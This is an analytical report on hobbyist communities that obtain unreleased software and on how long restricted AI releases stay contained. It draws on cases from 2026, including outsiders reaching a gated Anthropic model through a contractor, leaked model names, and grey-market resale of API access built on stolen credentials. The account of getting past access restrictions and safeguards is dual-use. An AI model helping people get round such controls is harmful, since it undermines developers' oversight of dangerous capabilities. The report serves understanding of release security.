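# Enthusiast communities that hunt unreleased software, and how long restricted AI releases stay contained

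## Who hunts unreleased software, and what is a staged AI release?

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company offered it only to selected organisations. A handful of people in a private online forum were using it the same day, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Standard's article *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users*.

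People have hunted unreleased software as a hobby for decades, and this group belongs to a recent branch of it. The Next Web described the group's channel on Discord, a chat service, as a place for gathering intelligence on unreleased AI models. Older branches collect test versions of operating systems, search video game files for unannounced characters, or race to copy films before they reach the shops. All of them produce leaks. A leak occurs when a product, or information about it, appears outside the circle its maker allowed. A maker can cause one by shipping too much in an update, so a leak need not involve a broken promise or a broken law. The record of these communities is one place to look for evidence of how long a developer can keep a restricted AI model inside the circle.

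### The communities

The communities differ most in where they get their material. People who read app code get theirs from products that anyone can install. Jane Manchun Wong, a software engineer from Hong Kong and the subject of the BBC's *Jane Manchun Wong*, took apart the published Facebook and Instagram apps and posted pictures of unannounced features, including the first detailed look at Facebook's dating service. She could find them because companies use feature flags, switches in shipped software that hide or show a feature without a new version. Companies put the code for an experiment into the app that everybody downloads, turn it on for a few users, and turn it on for the rest at launch. Until then, the feature stays hidden on millions of phones. Wong did this as a hobby and needed no source inside the companies. The Next Web (2018) quoted Josh Constine of the news site TechCrunch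 as observing that earlier tipsters typically did need one.

Datamining is reading the files or code of a published product to find traces of unreleased ones. Wong's work is a form of it, but the term is most common among video game players, who draw on both public and private sources. Shin (2026), in *Dataminers, Beta Testers, and Fan Translators*, studied fans of gacha games, in which players pay for random draws of characters. New characters, features and even story scenes commonly circulate among these fans months before the official announcement. Dataminers supply some of this from the game's files. Beta testers supply more, in breach of any non-disclosure agreements they have signed. Fan translators add material from the Chinese version of a game, so some of what players abroad treat as a preview is already available in China. Shin writes partly from experience helping to run one such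 translation site. Fans share the finds in closed Telegram chats and Discord channels as well as open forums.

People who examine released software can easily move on to holding leaked software. KitGuru's *Dataminers get hold of Killing Floor 3, 2XKO and more* describes a Discord group that had uploaded early builds (compiled versions) of games that were still unreleased. The group called its work datamining, but someone had to leak the builds before anyone could mine them.

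Much of what collectors of test builds keep is old. Andrew Whyman founded BetaArchive, one of the largest collections, on 17 August 2006, after a site called OSBetaArchive.com had closed. BetaWiki's *BetaArchive* puts the collection at more than 40,000 releases and over 100 terabytes, a mixture of pre-release software and "abandonware", which is software its makers no longer sell or support. For years, newcomers got access to the file server by registering on the forum and then contributing a release, which rewarded people who could supply something the archive lacked. BetaArchive ended this special access in 2023 and now offers downloads only through its database. WinWorld, a similar site whose operators call it an online museum, opens its whole library to everyone. Both sites hold some test builds that were public when they were new and others that a tester, an employee or a business partner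 leaked. Taking a product off sale does not end its copyright.

The warez scene, which dates from the early 1980s, is an illegal, closed network of groups that copy commercial software and media and compete to release them first. *Order in the Warez Scene* (Chandra, 2016) describes a strict division of labour inside each group, in which one member supplies the product, another "cracks" it (removes the copy protection), and others test and package the result. Independent boards then rank the groups. Suppliers may buy a copy, but they also use insiders in computer shops and software companies, and groups have many times had a product before it went on sale. Outsiders cannot watch the closed channels, so Chandra relied on the text files that groups attach to their releases, including 18,398 from 432 groups that specialised in PC games. These files are good evidence of the scene's rules, but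 they are partly advertisements in which groups boast to their rivals, and a group that failed to get a product early had no reason to write one.

In August 2020, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accused three men of belonging to the Sparks Group, which spread films and television shows (*Acting U.S. Attorney Announces Federal Charges*). The indictments alleged that members misled wholesale distributors about why they wanted discs before the retail date, copied the discs, and posted photographs of the original packaging to prove the copies were genuine. If the allegations are true, the group did not need to breach a studio's security, because the discs had already left the studio.

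People who hunt unreleased AI models span most of this range. TestingCatalog is at the public end. It started in 2014 as a beta-testing community for Android apps, turned to news about unreleased app features in 2018, and is now a publication about AI products that Alexey Shabanov runs from Berlin. According to its *About us* page, contributors watch live products, public builds, release notes and developer documentation, and follow up signals from others in the community. They label what they publish by the strength of the evidence, from confirmed, through rolling out or in testing, down to rumour. One contributor, who writes as M1Astra, claims one of the strongest records in reporting unreleased AI models before the companies do. Another, MarsForTech, promises to hunt down "the next generation of AI models before they ship". These are self-descriptions, and a rumour can start with an insider,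 but the contributors mostly work by watching what is publicly visible.

The Discord group that gained access to Mythos Preview did so partly because one of its members was a contractor for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), which cited Bloomberg's account. People curious about the same unannounced models therefore range from those who read public documentation to those who use a system without permission.

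### Weights, hosted access and the gate

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. A developer who wants to keep control offers hosted access instead of releasing the weights. The model stays on servers that the developer or its partners run, users send requests and receive answers, and the developer can watch the traffic and cut a user off.

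Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines such a model as "open-weight", even if its training data and code stay private. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself. It acknowledges that a developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can close a model once its weights are public.

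A staged release makes a product available in steps, to more people or in stronger versions each time. The standard example in AI is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in steps during 2019. A restricted, or gated, release is a stage at which only chosen people or organisations may use the product.

Mythos Preview began as a restricted release of this kind. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. All of them had hosted access, through Anthropic's own service or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. By June, about 150 organisations had been given the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026).

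In the same month, Anthropic changed what it restricted by releasing one underlying model in two forms (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 went to everyone, with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The arrangement was still in place in November, when *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for the less guarded form through verification programmes.

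OpenAI had introduced a similar scheme in May. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards for general use, the same model with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive, in a limited preview for those who protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and did not expect this first preview to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The scheme therefore has a weakness that the restrictions on Mythos Preview did not have, because an outsider who got past the safeguards on the public version would gain much of what the restricted version offers.

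Developers give two main reasons for staging a release. The better known is to give defenders what Anthropic calls "a head start", so that the organisations behind widely used software can find and repair flaws before attackers have a tool that finds the same ones. The other is to allow time to test the model and build safeguards for a wider release. The programmer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic as saying that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It first wanted safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to refine them on a less risky model. Willison thought that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. OpenAI expects access to broaden as its checks on users and its monitoring improve.

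Early access is worth something only if the defenders finish their work in time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, writes the condition for an exclusive head start as

T_P < min(T_S, τ)

where T_P is the time the chosen defenders need to put protection in place, T_S is the time a capable adversary needs to get an adequate substitute for the model, and τ is the date of public release. Suppose the repairs take four months and a comparable model reaches attackers after two. The defenders have then had early access and perhaps done useful work, but they have missed the window. Commey's model leaves out leakage from the chosen recipients, so it describes a gate that holds.

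Two more intervals are useful for comparing cases. Lead time is how long before the official release outsiders found or leaked a product. It suits games, films and phone software, which have release dates, but not Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had no plan to release generally. The better measure for a restricted release is the time to first unauthorised access, which runs from the start of the restricted release to the first known use by an outsider. For Mythos Preview that was less than a day. The true interval may be shorter than the recorded one, because an outsider who keeps quiet is never counted.

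### Four kinds of escape

A headline about a "leaked model" can refer to any of four quite different events.

| What gets out | Everyday example | Counterpart in AI | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the product | A photograph of next year's phone appears online | A model's name turns up in published code before launch | Change the plan or announce early |
| Use of the product | A neighbour watches films on a borrowed streaming password | Outsiders send requests to a hosted model | Cut off the access, once somebody notices it |
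| A copy of the product | Somebody copies a film disc and passes the file around | The weights circulate | Pursue those who spread it, without getting the copies back |
| An equivalent that someone else makes | A rival bakery works out a cake by taste and sells its own | Another developer builds a model of similar ability | Very little |

Knowledge is usually the mildest of these. It cannot be withdrawn once it is public, but knowing that a model exists does not enable anyone to do what the model does. Usually, it only spoils an announcement or alerts competitors. It can still lead to something worse. According to Fortune, information about Anthropic's past practices from an earlier leak helped the Discord group find Mythos Preview.

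Unauthorised use is the kind of escape that a developer can stop, which is the main advantage of hosted access. But an outsider who has used the model to find software flaws still has the list after losing access. The developer also has to discover the intruder first, and the Discord group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks after the announcement. According to the same story, the members had not used the model for cyberattacks, but this was their choice and not a result of the access restrictions.

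Once outsiders have a copy of a model's weights, the developer can no longer decide who uses the model, watch what they do with it or withdraw it. Tse and colleagues add that anyone who strips out the safeguards can pass the altered version on. Commey's model counts this as a one-time loss, separate from ordinary misuse, because copied weights cannot be recovered. Unlike the films copied in the warez scene, which play on any laptop, the largest AI models need substantial computing power and expertise to run, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger from those models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

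Another developer can release an equivalent model without any leak. On 7 May 2026, a month after the Mythos announcement, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had performed nearly as well as Mythos Preview in recent security tests of finding and exploiting software bugs. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards about two weeks earlier. How close an equivalent comes depends on the task, and Commey notes that a model may match another at discovering vulnerabilities but not at carrying out an intrusion on its own. But Anthropic could not have revoked GPT-5.5, and perfect security around Mythos Preview would not have delayed GPT-5.5's release.

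## How do enthusiasts find and spread products before release?

Enthusiasts mostly find information about a product, usually through work the company has to do before launch. The company must put code on customers' devices, load files onto servers, give partners a name and a price, and let people outside the development team try the product. Each of these tasks can leave traces that outsiders can see.

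### Where the traces come from

Feature flags leave traces in operating systems as well as in phone apps. Microsoft compiled build 9907, a test version of Windows 10, on 10 December 2014. BetaWiki's *Windows 10 build 9907 (fbl_awesome1501)* lists several hidden features that people later found in it, including a new clock, a new volume control and a version of the Start menu. Microsoft's development process makes such leftovers hard to avoid. According to BetaWiki's *Windows build FAQ*, teams of around 25 developers each work on a separate "branch", a parallel copy of the code, and merge their changes into the main version on a schedule. A build therefore contains work at different stages, and hiding an unfinished part is usually easier than removing it.

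Collectors obtained build 9907 because Microsoft had left it on a public server. In January 2015 a user of the BetaArchive forum posted links to several test builds of Windows 10 that anyone could download from Microsoft's update service. Neowin's *Several Windows 10 builds "leaked" via Windows Update* listed four of them, numbered between 9918 and 9925, and noted that other users fetched even older builds before Microsoft blocked the downloads. Delivering whole builds through Windows Update was new at the time. An update service has to serve huge numbers of ordinary PCs, so it keeps its files at addresses that any PC can reach, and sometimes an unannounced file is protected only because outsiders don't know its address.

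The leak was of little use to anyone but collectors. Members of Microsoft's public testing programme already had build 9926, which was newer than anything in the leak, and nobody reported finding a feature that the official build lacked.

Outsiders got even less from other discoveries on the same service. A single server can leak a working copy, an encrypted file or just a file name. Pureinfotech reported that anyone could download build 10061 from Microsoft's servers, but no one could install it without the encryption key, which was different from the one Microsoft used for public previews. For some other builds, outsiders could read only the file names. BetaWiki's *Windows 10/Windows Update builds* lists these names and notes that there was no known way to obtain the builds themselves.

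Anthropic made a comparable mistake in March 2026. Companies draft web pages in a content management system, where a setting typically decides whether a draft is public. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to launch new ‘Claude Mythos’ model with advanced reasoning features* (2026), a configuration error left a folder of 3,000 files publicly accessible, including a draft of the post announcing Claude Mythos. On 26 March Anthropic confirmed to Fortune that it had finished training the model and was testing it with early customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, so outsiders knew about the model twelve days before the official announcement.

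Enthusiasts can learn a product's name before release even if no files leak. Programs that connect to an AI model have to recognise its name, and developers have good reason to add it early so that everything works on launch day. If the program is open source, anyone can read the change. In July 2025 TestingCatalog reported references to "Gemini Beta 3.0 Pro" in the code of Gemini CLI, a Google tool for programmers, and signs of GPT-5 in a code repository for biosecurity research. Cloud companies also have to prepare early, because they cannot sell a model until their systems contain its name, price and limits. According to 新智元's *突发！Fable 5.5现身Azure，硬刚谷歌新模型* (2026), an October article from a Chinese AI news outlet, the catalogue of Microsoft's Azure cloud had an entry for "Claude Fable 5.5". The entry marked it as generally available, although Anthropic had announced no such model.

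Developers sometimes disclose unreleased models in their own safety documents. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 mentioned an internal system called Model 2 that outperformed Claude Mythos 5, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026). Gizchina called the model secret, although Anthropic had disclosed it in a document that most people would skip. Anthropic also accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, which Gizchina covered separately. Source code can reveal much more than a model's name, because it can contain unfinished features and the flags that hide them.

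Enthusiasts get some unreleased products from people who received them legitimately. According to BetaWiki, most of the Windows builds that collectors found before 2014 came from testing programmes. In one of these, Microsoft sent weekly builds to companies that needed the unfinished system to make their drivers and applications work with it. Microsoft also mailed discs every week to testers of Windows Me, and its tests of Windows Vista involved millions of people. BetaWiki considers such widely distributed builds far more likely to leak. Other builds turn up years later on discs or floppies in the personal archives of former employees. In a thread on WinWorld's forum, *How do leakers leak old Windows builds?*, one collector advised a newcomer that the best way to find uncommon software was to meet people who had worked with it in person. The contractor in the group that used Mythos Preview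 was a similar kind of insider, but could help others get access to a running service rather than a disc.

Finally, a company may let the public use an unreleased product and hide only its name. On 30 April 2024, Willison (2024) quoted the policy of LMSYS, an organisation that ran a website for comparing chatbots. Developers could submit models for public testing before release, and LMSYS would show them under anonymous names. It counted a model as unreleased if its weights were not open and no public service offered it. This testing gives developers opinions from people who do not know whose model they are judging. Because users have permission to use the model, enthusiasts only have to uncover its identity.

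Hunters believe that Anthropic ran a test of this kind inside its own products in the autumn of 2026. The company had released Fable 5.1 on 1 September (Birchler, 2026, *Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are here*). On 18 September two developers who post as notjazii and chetaslua noticed that a model labelled Fable 5.1 was giving answers that should have been beyond it. 新智元's *Fable 5.5突袭上线！全网首测，真超级智能来了* (2026) describes their method, which many others used when the same thing happened again on 2 October. They asked the model, with web search off, whether it knew "Tibo, the reset guy". Tibo is Thibault Sottiaux, who runs OpenAI's coding agent Codex and is known among programmers for resetting everybody's usage limits after a fault. Fable 5.1 confused him with another French developer when reached directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API), but the version inside Claude Code understood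 the reference.

The test relies on a model learning mostly from data collected before a certain date. A newer model's data includes more recent gossip, so the hunters concluded that Anthropic was sending some requests to an unannounced successor. The inference is clever but rests on little evidence. A model can give different answers to the same question, and an app may give it background information that the API does not. The comparison would be much stronger with many questions and repeated trials.

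### From a private chat to a permanent record

Many finds first circulate in closed or semi-closed groups. In June 2026 the name "Claude-Mythos-5" appeared in a list of new models on a Discord server called Dev Mode. TheWinCentral put the sighting at about 12:51 UTC and reported that somebody quickly moved the entry to the trash. Enthusiasts hurried to save screenshots. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 three days later.

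Speed matters at this stage because a trace tends to disappear once it attracts attention. Microsoft, for example, closed the hole in Windows Update after the links appeared on BetaArchive. Publishing a find lets outsiders check the original but also alerts the company, so a group that keeps the find private has longer to explore it.

Other people can check a trace themselves if it is still on a public web page. If it appeared only on one user's screen, they can only judge the screenshot, and reposts of it add no evidence. Anyone with basic knowledge of a web browser can change the text on a page before taking a screenshot.

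Specialist sites get their finds from public posts and tips. Neowin learned of the Windows builds from a reader named Jan, and TestingCatalog watches the same social media accounts as everyone else in the field. The general press can get an answer from the company, which hobbyists rarely do. In the March 2026 case, Anthropic's statement to Fortune settled within a day or so what might otherwise have remained a rumour about a draft.

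Publicity can also turn uncertain findings into apparent fact. On 2 October, 新智元 ran an article with a headline announcing a surprise launch of Fable 5.5 and the arrival of true superintelligence. The outlet then reported as fact that Claude's web version had quietly begun to serve the new model. It wrote only further down that a different model was *probably* answering behind the Fable 5.1 label. Someone who read only the headline would have thought the product had launched, which it had not.

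Archives and wikis come last and preserve the find after the company has removed the original. BetaWiki, which documents builds but does not distribute them, benefits from Microsoft's practice of labeling each build with a string that gives its number, the branch it came from, and the date and time compilation started. Collectors can use this string to place a build in the history of Windows without relying on whoever supplied it.

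Such records can help correct press reports. Bowden's *Beta Collectors*, a news item about the builds on the Windows Update server, is dated 15 October 2019, but BetaWiki records that build 9907 reached the public on 29 January 2015. Bowden's text supports the earlier date, since it treats build 9926 as the newest one anybody could have hoped to get. The 2019 date is probably an artefact of the website, and relying on it would place the leak more than four years too late.

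### The sightings of 1 and 2 November 2026

Two finds at the start of November 2026 went through most of these stages in less than a day. The fullest account is *一夜之间，GPT-6.2 Astra 和 Fable 5.5 双双曝光，AI 圈疯狂 11 月要来了* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

The simpler of the two concerned OpenAI. On 1 November, the X user TokenGremlin reported that an unknown name, "gpt-6.2-astra", had appeared in some people's Codex usage statistics. A screenshot from one account showed about 80% of its use under GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI offered at the time, and 19.8% under GPT-6.2 Astra. The model menu still showed only the old name. Other people found the new name in records returned by OpenAI's API, and some claimed to have called the model successfully.

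OpenAI was probably testing the new model on a portion of ordinary requests. For such a test to be useful, a company has to record which model answered each request, and the internal label seems to have appeared on a page that customers could see. If so, the users hadn't broken into anything, because OpenAI had given them the model and accidentally revealed its name.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The model arrived in Codex, ChatGPT Work and the API at the same time. The hunters were therefore 16 days ahead of the release, give or take a day for time zones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* confirms that they had the name exactly right.

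The other find is harder to interpret. Late on 1 November a technology blogger who posts as kimmonismus reported that the code of Anthropic's website contained the name "Claude Mythos 5.5". It appeared in a hidden heading on the Mythos product page and in image descriptions that browsers normally do not display. TestingCatalog guessed from the post that Anthropic was preparing a new generation of models. Early on 2 November chetaslua counted six mentions of Mythos 5.5 in the code, while the visible text still described Mythos 5.1. Another user then reported that Anthropic had deleted the mentions.

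The sighting prompted people to look back at an older clue. On 13 October, the name "claude-fable-5-5" had appeared in a price list in LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects software to many AI models. The entry disappeared from LiteLLM, but a copy remained in the model catalogue of another project, MLflow.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, eight days after the website sighting. It has not publicly explained the "5.5", which could have appeared for several reasons.

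One possible explanation is that the number was a typo. Such mistakes do happen, and Anthropic's changelog for the Mythos Preview system card records that it corrected two typos in model names the day after publication. But a typo on Anthropic's website would not explain why the same number had appeared in Microsoft's catalogue and LiteLLM's price list more than two weeks earlier.

The hunters may have helped to spread the number 5.5. In September they called the mystery model Fable 5.2. By 2 October they had switched to 5.5, because Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models had both moved to that number and they assumed that Fable would follow. An outside contributor to LiteLLM's open-source price list could have seen the rumour and added an entry, which other hunters would then have taken for independent confirmation. This might explain the LiteLLM entry, but it is unlikely to explain why the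 number appeared in the code of Anthropic's own website, unless the screenshots were fake.

Another possibility is that Anthropic planned to call the model 5.5 and changed its mind. The timing fits, since you would expect a company to edit its product page shortly before a launch. The price fits less well. According to the details that circulated, the October entry listed $10 per million input tokens (the units of text a model reads) and $50 per million output tokens. Those were Fable 5's prices in June, but Fable 5.2 went on sale at $8 and $40. Anthropic could have cut the price late, or whoever made the entry could have copied an old price as a placeholder.

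The last possibility is that Fable 5.5 is a separate model that Anthropic has not released. No public information rules this out. A name change is the simplest explanation that fits most of the clues, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

The choice makes a difference to the lead time, as the 2026 cases show.

| First public sign | Date | Official launch | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft announcement of Claude Mythos | 26 March | Mythos Preview, 7 April | 12 days |
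| "Claude-Mythos-5" on a Discord server | 6 June | Mythos 5, 9 June | 3 days |
| Surprising answers under the Fable 5.1 label | 18 September | Fable 5.2, 9 November | 52 days, if it was the same model |
| "Mythos 5.5" in Anthropic's website code | 1 November | Mythos 5.2, 9 November | 8 days, if it was the same model |
| "gpt-6.2-astra" in Codex statistics | 1 November | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | 16 days |

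If the mystery model of September was an early version of Fable 5.2, hunters noticed it more than seven weeks before launch, and the website code only confirmed it later. If it was something else, they had about a week's notice of the new models. The table also omits every model that hunters failed to spot before launch, so the average would overstate how much warning they usually get.

### How accurate are leaks?

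Hunters are better at finding real traces of unreleased products than at interpreting them correctly, but TestingCatalog clearly did both in July 2025. It reported that OpenAI was preparing an "Agent Mode" for ChatGPT that would operate a browser, connect to Google Drive and produce reports for download. On 17 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which worked in a browser, edited files and could connect to other services.

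In the same run of posts, TestingCatalog changed its guess about "Kingfall", a code name that the community associated with a strong unreleased Google model. It first suggested that Kingfall might be connected with Gemini 3, but a few posts later it used the name for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think, a different product. TestingCatalog worded both posts as possibilities, and the code name itself may have been genuine.

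A feature that hunters find also may not work or ever ship. In the same month, TestingCatalog described learning tools that Google and OpenAI were developing for their chatbots, and noted that both were still inactive. Companies drop many of the things they build, so a hunter can read the code correctly and still report a feature that never ships.

Predicted release dates deserve less trust than predicted names. On 2 October, 新智元 thought Fable 5.5 might arrive the following week, but Anthropic's next Fable model did not arrive for more than five weeks. In early November, according to 爱范儿, people expected the release that week, the next week or in the middle of the month. With guesses this varied, somebody was almost certain to be right and could later point to their post as proof of inside knowledge.

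Claims about what an unreleased model can do are the hardest to check. On 1 November notjazii posted a 36-second video comparing 3D scenes from Claude Opus 5.5 with scenes supposedly made by Fable 5.5. A second video, about 92 seconds long, showed a Minecraft-style game supposedly produced by Fable 5.5 from a single prompt in one to two hours. Other developers posted a sailing ship and a sports car. As 爱范儿 pointed out, none of the videos came with full prompts, logs or source code, so viewers had to trust the posters about which model had made them and whether it had succeeded at the first attempt. The videos may be authentic, but someone who wanted attention could have made the same clips with a model already on sale, and hardly anyone would have been able to tell.

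Even an honest report of an unreleased model can mislead, because the developer may still be changing the model. Some early testers of GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops or abandoned tasks too soon. OpenAI believed that some of these reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026). The company had an obvious interest in this explanation, but it also acknowledged that the experience of using the models still needed work.

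Companies sometimes want outsiders to see a product early. The collector on WinWorld's forum objected to calling every test version a leak, because Microsoft used its pre-releases as free advertising and IT offices in the 1990s had piles of Windows test discs. With AI models, observers often suspect a similar motive behind an apparent accident. When the Azure entry for Fable 5.5 was found, 新智元 presented it as an attempt by Anthropic to spoil Google's launch of Gemini 4 Argon, planned for 14 October. In November some people expected a new model to accompany Anthropic's stock market flotation. Neither theory came with evidence of intent, and in a busy industry almost any date falls near a rival's launch or a financial event. The Mythos 5.5 references were reportedly deleted by the next morning, which gave the hunters more to post about but suggests a mistake rather than a campaign.

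## Why do they do it?

Most people who hunt unreleased software earn nothing from it, and some risk prosecution. Their motives influence which products they go after and what they do once they have access. Someone who wants recognition will publish a find quickly, but people who only want to play with a new model may keep it quiet. Researchers have studied these motives most closely in the warez scene. There is less evidence about people who read app code or hunt AI models, and it comes mostly from what they post about themselves.

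### Recognition and the race to be first

Chandra concluded that the main motive in the warez scene is reputation among other groups. A group earns it by releasing the first working copy, ideally on the day the product goes on sale. Coming second damages a group's reputation, and other groups mark the duplicate as bad and remove it, even if its makers did not know about the earlier one. A group may release the same game again only if the first version was faulty, and it must explain the fault. In November 2008, for example, a group called Alias justified its copy of a racing game by pointing out that a rival's installer did not work.

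The groups were likely to talk about reputation in such boastful release notes, whatever their private reasons. Chandra also sorted the material without a second reader to check the categories.

In *Welcome to the scene*, Décary-Hétu, Morselli and Leman-Langlois (2012) used an index of warez releases from 2003 to 2009 to map the relations between groups as a network and compare each group's output with the recognition it received from others. The scene had 3,164 active groups in those years, and most lasted no more than two months. The network had some local clusters but no group at its centre. According to Chandra's summary of the study, the groups with high reputations were those that kept putting out good releases over a long period.

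The correlation between a group's output and its recognition is what we would expect if groups work for esteem, but it doesn't prove that they do. A group that simply enjoyed cracking software would also release a lot and become well known. A famous group also probably finds it easier to recruit good suppliers, which would help it release more.

Members also compete for standing. Eve (2021), in *Warez*, describes couriers, the members who move finished releases between private servers, racing one another to deliver each file. Weekly charts rank them by how much they have uploaded. Some couriers use software that makes the transfers automatically, which other members frown on but which seems to be widespread. Eve compares this competition to high-frequency trading on the stock market, where firms also spend heavily to be slightly faster than their rivals. In Eve's account, members care less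 about the films and games themselves than about how early they can get them, so a person who can obtain PlayStation games five months before launch has far more standing than one who gets music on the day it goes on sale.

People who hunt AI models also race to be first, but in public. In early June 2026, rumours spread about an unreleased Anthropic model called Oceanus. One post collected on longform.social advertised an "exclusive" output from Mythos, described it as among the first confirmed ones and promised a lot more soon. In another, chetaslua praised a 3D scene and credited the person who had supplied it. Warez groups similarly name every group that worked on a release.

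The two communities want recognition from different people. Warez groups want it from insiders and try to remain unknown to everyone else. The music piracy group Rabid Neurosis stopped putting its initials in its files after MTV News mentioned it in a story about an early leak of an Eminem album. An AI hunter who posts on X wants as many readers as possible. This makes the hunter easier for a developer to notice, and the developer may learn about a leak from the hunter's own posts.

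### Puzzles and old discs

Some people enjoy the search itself. Chandra found that harder copy protection attracted more interest from warez groups, and that they competed to break each new scheme first. Curiosity and competition are hard to separate in these groups, because solving the hardest puzzle also earns the most respect.

Television fans offer a clearer case. In *Convergence Culture* (2006), the media scholar Henry Jenkins described fans of the reality show *Survivor* who pooled clues to work out the results before broadcast. A fan known as ChillOne then posted results that he said he had picked up on a trip to Brazil, where the season was filmed. Some fans were delighted, but others complained that he had ruined the game by handing them the answer, which suggests that they wanted more than to know who won.

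The question about "Tibo, the reset guy" that hunters asked Fable 5.1 in September 2026 had a similar appeal. Anyone with a subscription could use it to test a theory about a hidden model, and the answer was fun to share even if the theory was wrong.

Preservation is a more plausible motive for collectors of test builds, since much of what they keep has no practical use. The Windows 10 builds they fetched from Microsoft's update service in 2015, for instance, were already out of date.

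Preservation does not obviously require obtaining a build before release, because an archive could ask a retired employee for the discs ten years later. A collector could reply that companies delete their test builds, so waiting risks losing them for good. That is a fair argument for collecting early, but it is also convenient for someone who wants to see the new version now.

Warez groups have much less respect for unfinished software than collectors do. In 1996, five leading groups that released PC games formed the Standards of Piracy Association and published a set of rules. They also banned a group called ROR for releasing "nothing but fakes and betas". Releasing a test build that a collector would treasure could get a warez group expelled, at least in the games branch of the scene. Warez records are therefore a poor guide to the circulation of test builds, because a group that cared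 about its standing had a reason to wait for the finished game.

### Gifts, politics and money

Because warez groups give their releases away, some researchers have looked for generous or political motives. In an ethnography set in 2001, Alf Rehn compared the scene to the potlatch, a Native American ceremony in which people gain honour by giving things away. Rehn later wrote of the scene's "honor economies" in *The politics of contraband* (2004). In this theory, groups that give are competing for honour, which fits the evidence on reputation quite well. Chandra objects that the theory explains why groups share, but not how the scene has survived decades of police raids and internal quarrels.

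*Piracy as Labour Struggle* offers a more political reading of digital piracy, as resistance in a struggle over how people organise digital work. It draws on the history of the Luddites, who broke machines to defend their crafts, and of Atlantic pirates, whose ships attracted sailors with more democratic conditions and a share of the profits. Eve rejects this kind of reading for the warez scene, arguing that the scene copies the competition and exchange of capitalism and is "not genuinely transgressive". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because piracy could weaken copyright owners even if the pirates themselves only wanted to climb a ranking.

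In *(Digital) Sharing Is (Analog) Caring*, Harman (2012) found people competing for money on deviantWarez, a file-sharing forum with 5,610 active members. Harman had set out to find anti-capitalist gift-giving there. Over 14 days, Harman counted more than 1,300 posts by the busiest uploaders, excluding accounts that posted automatically. These uploaders hardly spoke to one another and kept reposting the same popular material.

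They probably did it because the storage sites paid them per download. Of the two sites they used most, one offered two cents and the other four for each download from a rich country such as the United States, and both offered less elsewhere. Harman cites $1,000 a month as the income of a successful uploader, which would take between 25,000 and 50,000 downloads at those rates. Every copy of the same film posted by somebody else could reduce an uploader's income, which helps explain why the members behaved as rivals.

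None of the busiest uploaders agreed to an interview, which weakens the evidence. The direct statements about motives came from the people who ran the site, one of whom described making money as the ultimate goal. Harman inferred the rest from the payments and posting patterns. That is reasonable, but it is impossible to tell from a log of posts whether someone uploads for the money or would do it anyway and accepts the money as a bonus.

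Harman's result seems to contradict Chandra's, since warez groups have a strong norm against profit. The group RiTUEL, for example, wrote that it opposed any commercialisation of piracy and that its members bought their own games with wages from ordinary jobs. The results most likely differ because the two studies covered different people. Eve distinguishes the closed scene from the public sites below it, where users may well want free films or an income. However, at least two groups in the closed scene have asked for donations in bitcoin.

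Money also attracts people to AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* covered an investigation by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, into services that resell access to Anthropic's models. These services can offer such large discounts because some of them use stolen credentials, secretly substitute other models, or sell their customers' prompts and the answers as training data. Customers may therefore get a different model from the one they paid for and give away private information.

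Evidence of the same trade in unreleased models is weaker. Cyber Security News reported in June 2026 that somebody had allegedly resold access to the Oceanus model within hours of its reaching approved testers, at a premium rate of $16 per million input tokens. *Anthropic Mythos / Oceanus Rumor* (2026) listed most of the surrounding story as unconfirmed, including the claim that resale had caused a pause in testing. It also gave $16 as a rumoured price for the model itself, not a reseller's markup. At least one of the two accounts probably misreported the figure, so the resale is better treated as an allegation than as a known case.

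### How rules create supply

A community can get new material without paying for it by requiring newcomers to contribute a release. BetaArchive used to have this rule, according to BetaWiki. A user who wanted a single rare version of Windows first had to find something else to offer, perhaps by buying old discs or asking a former tester. The archive gained a build, and a user who had only wanted to download one learned how to find them.

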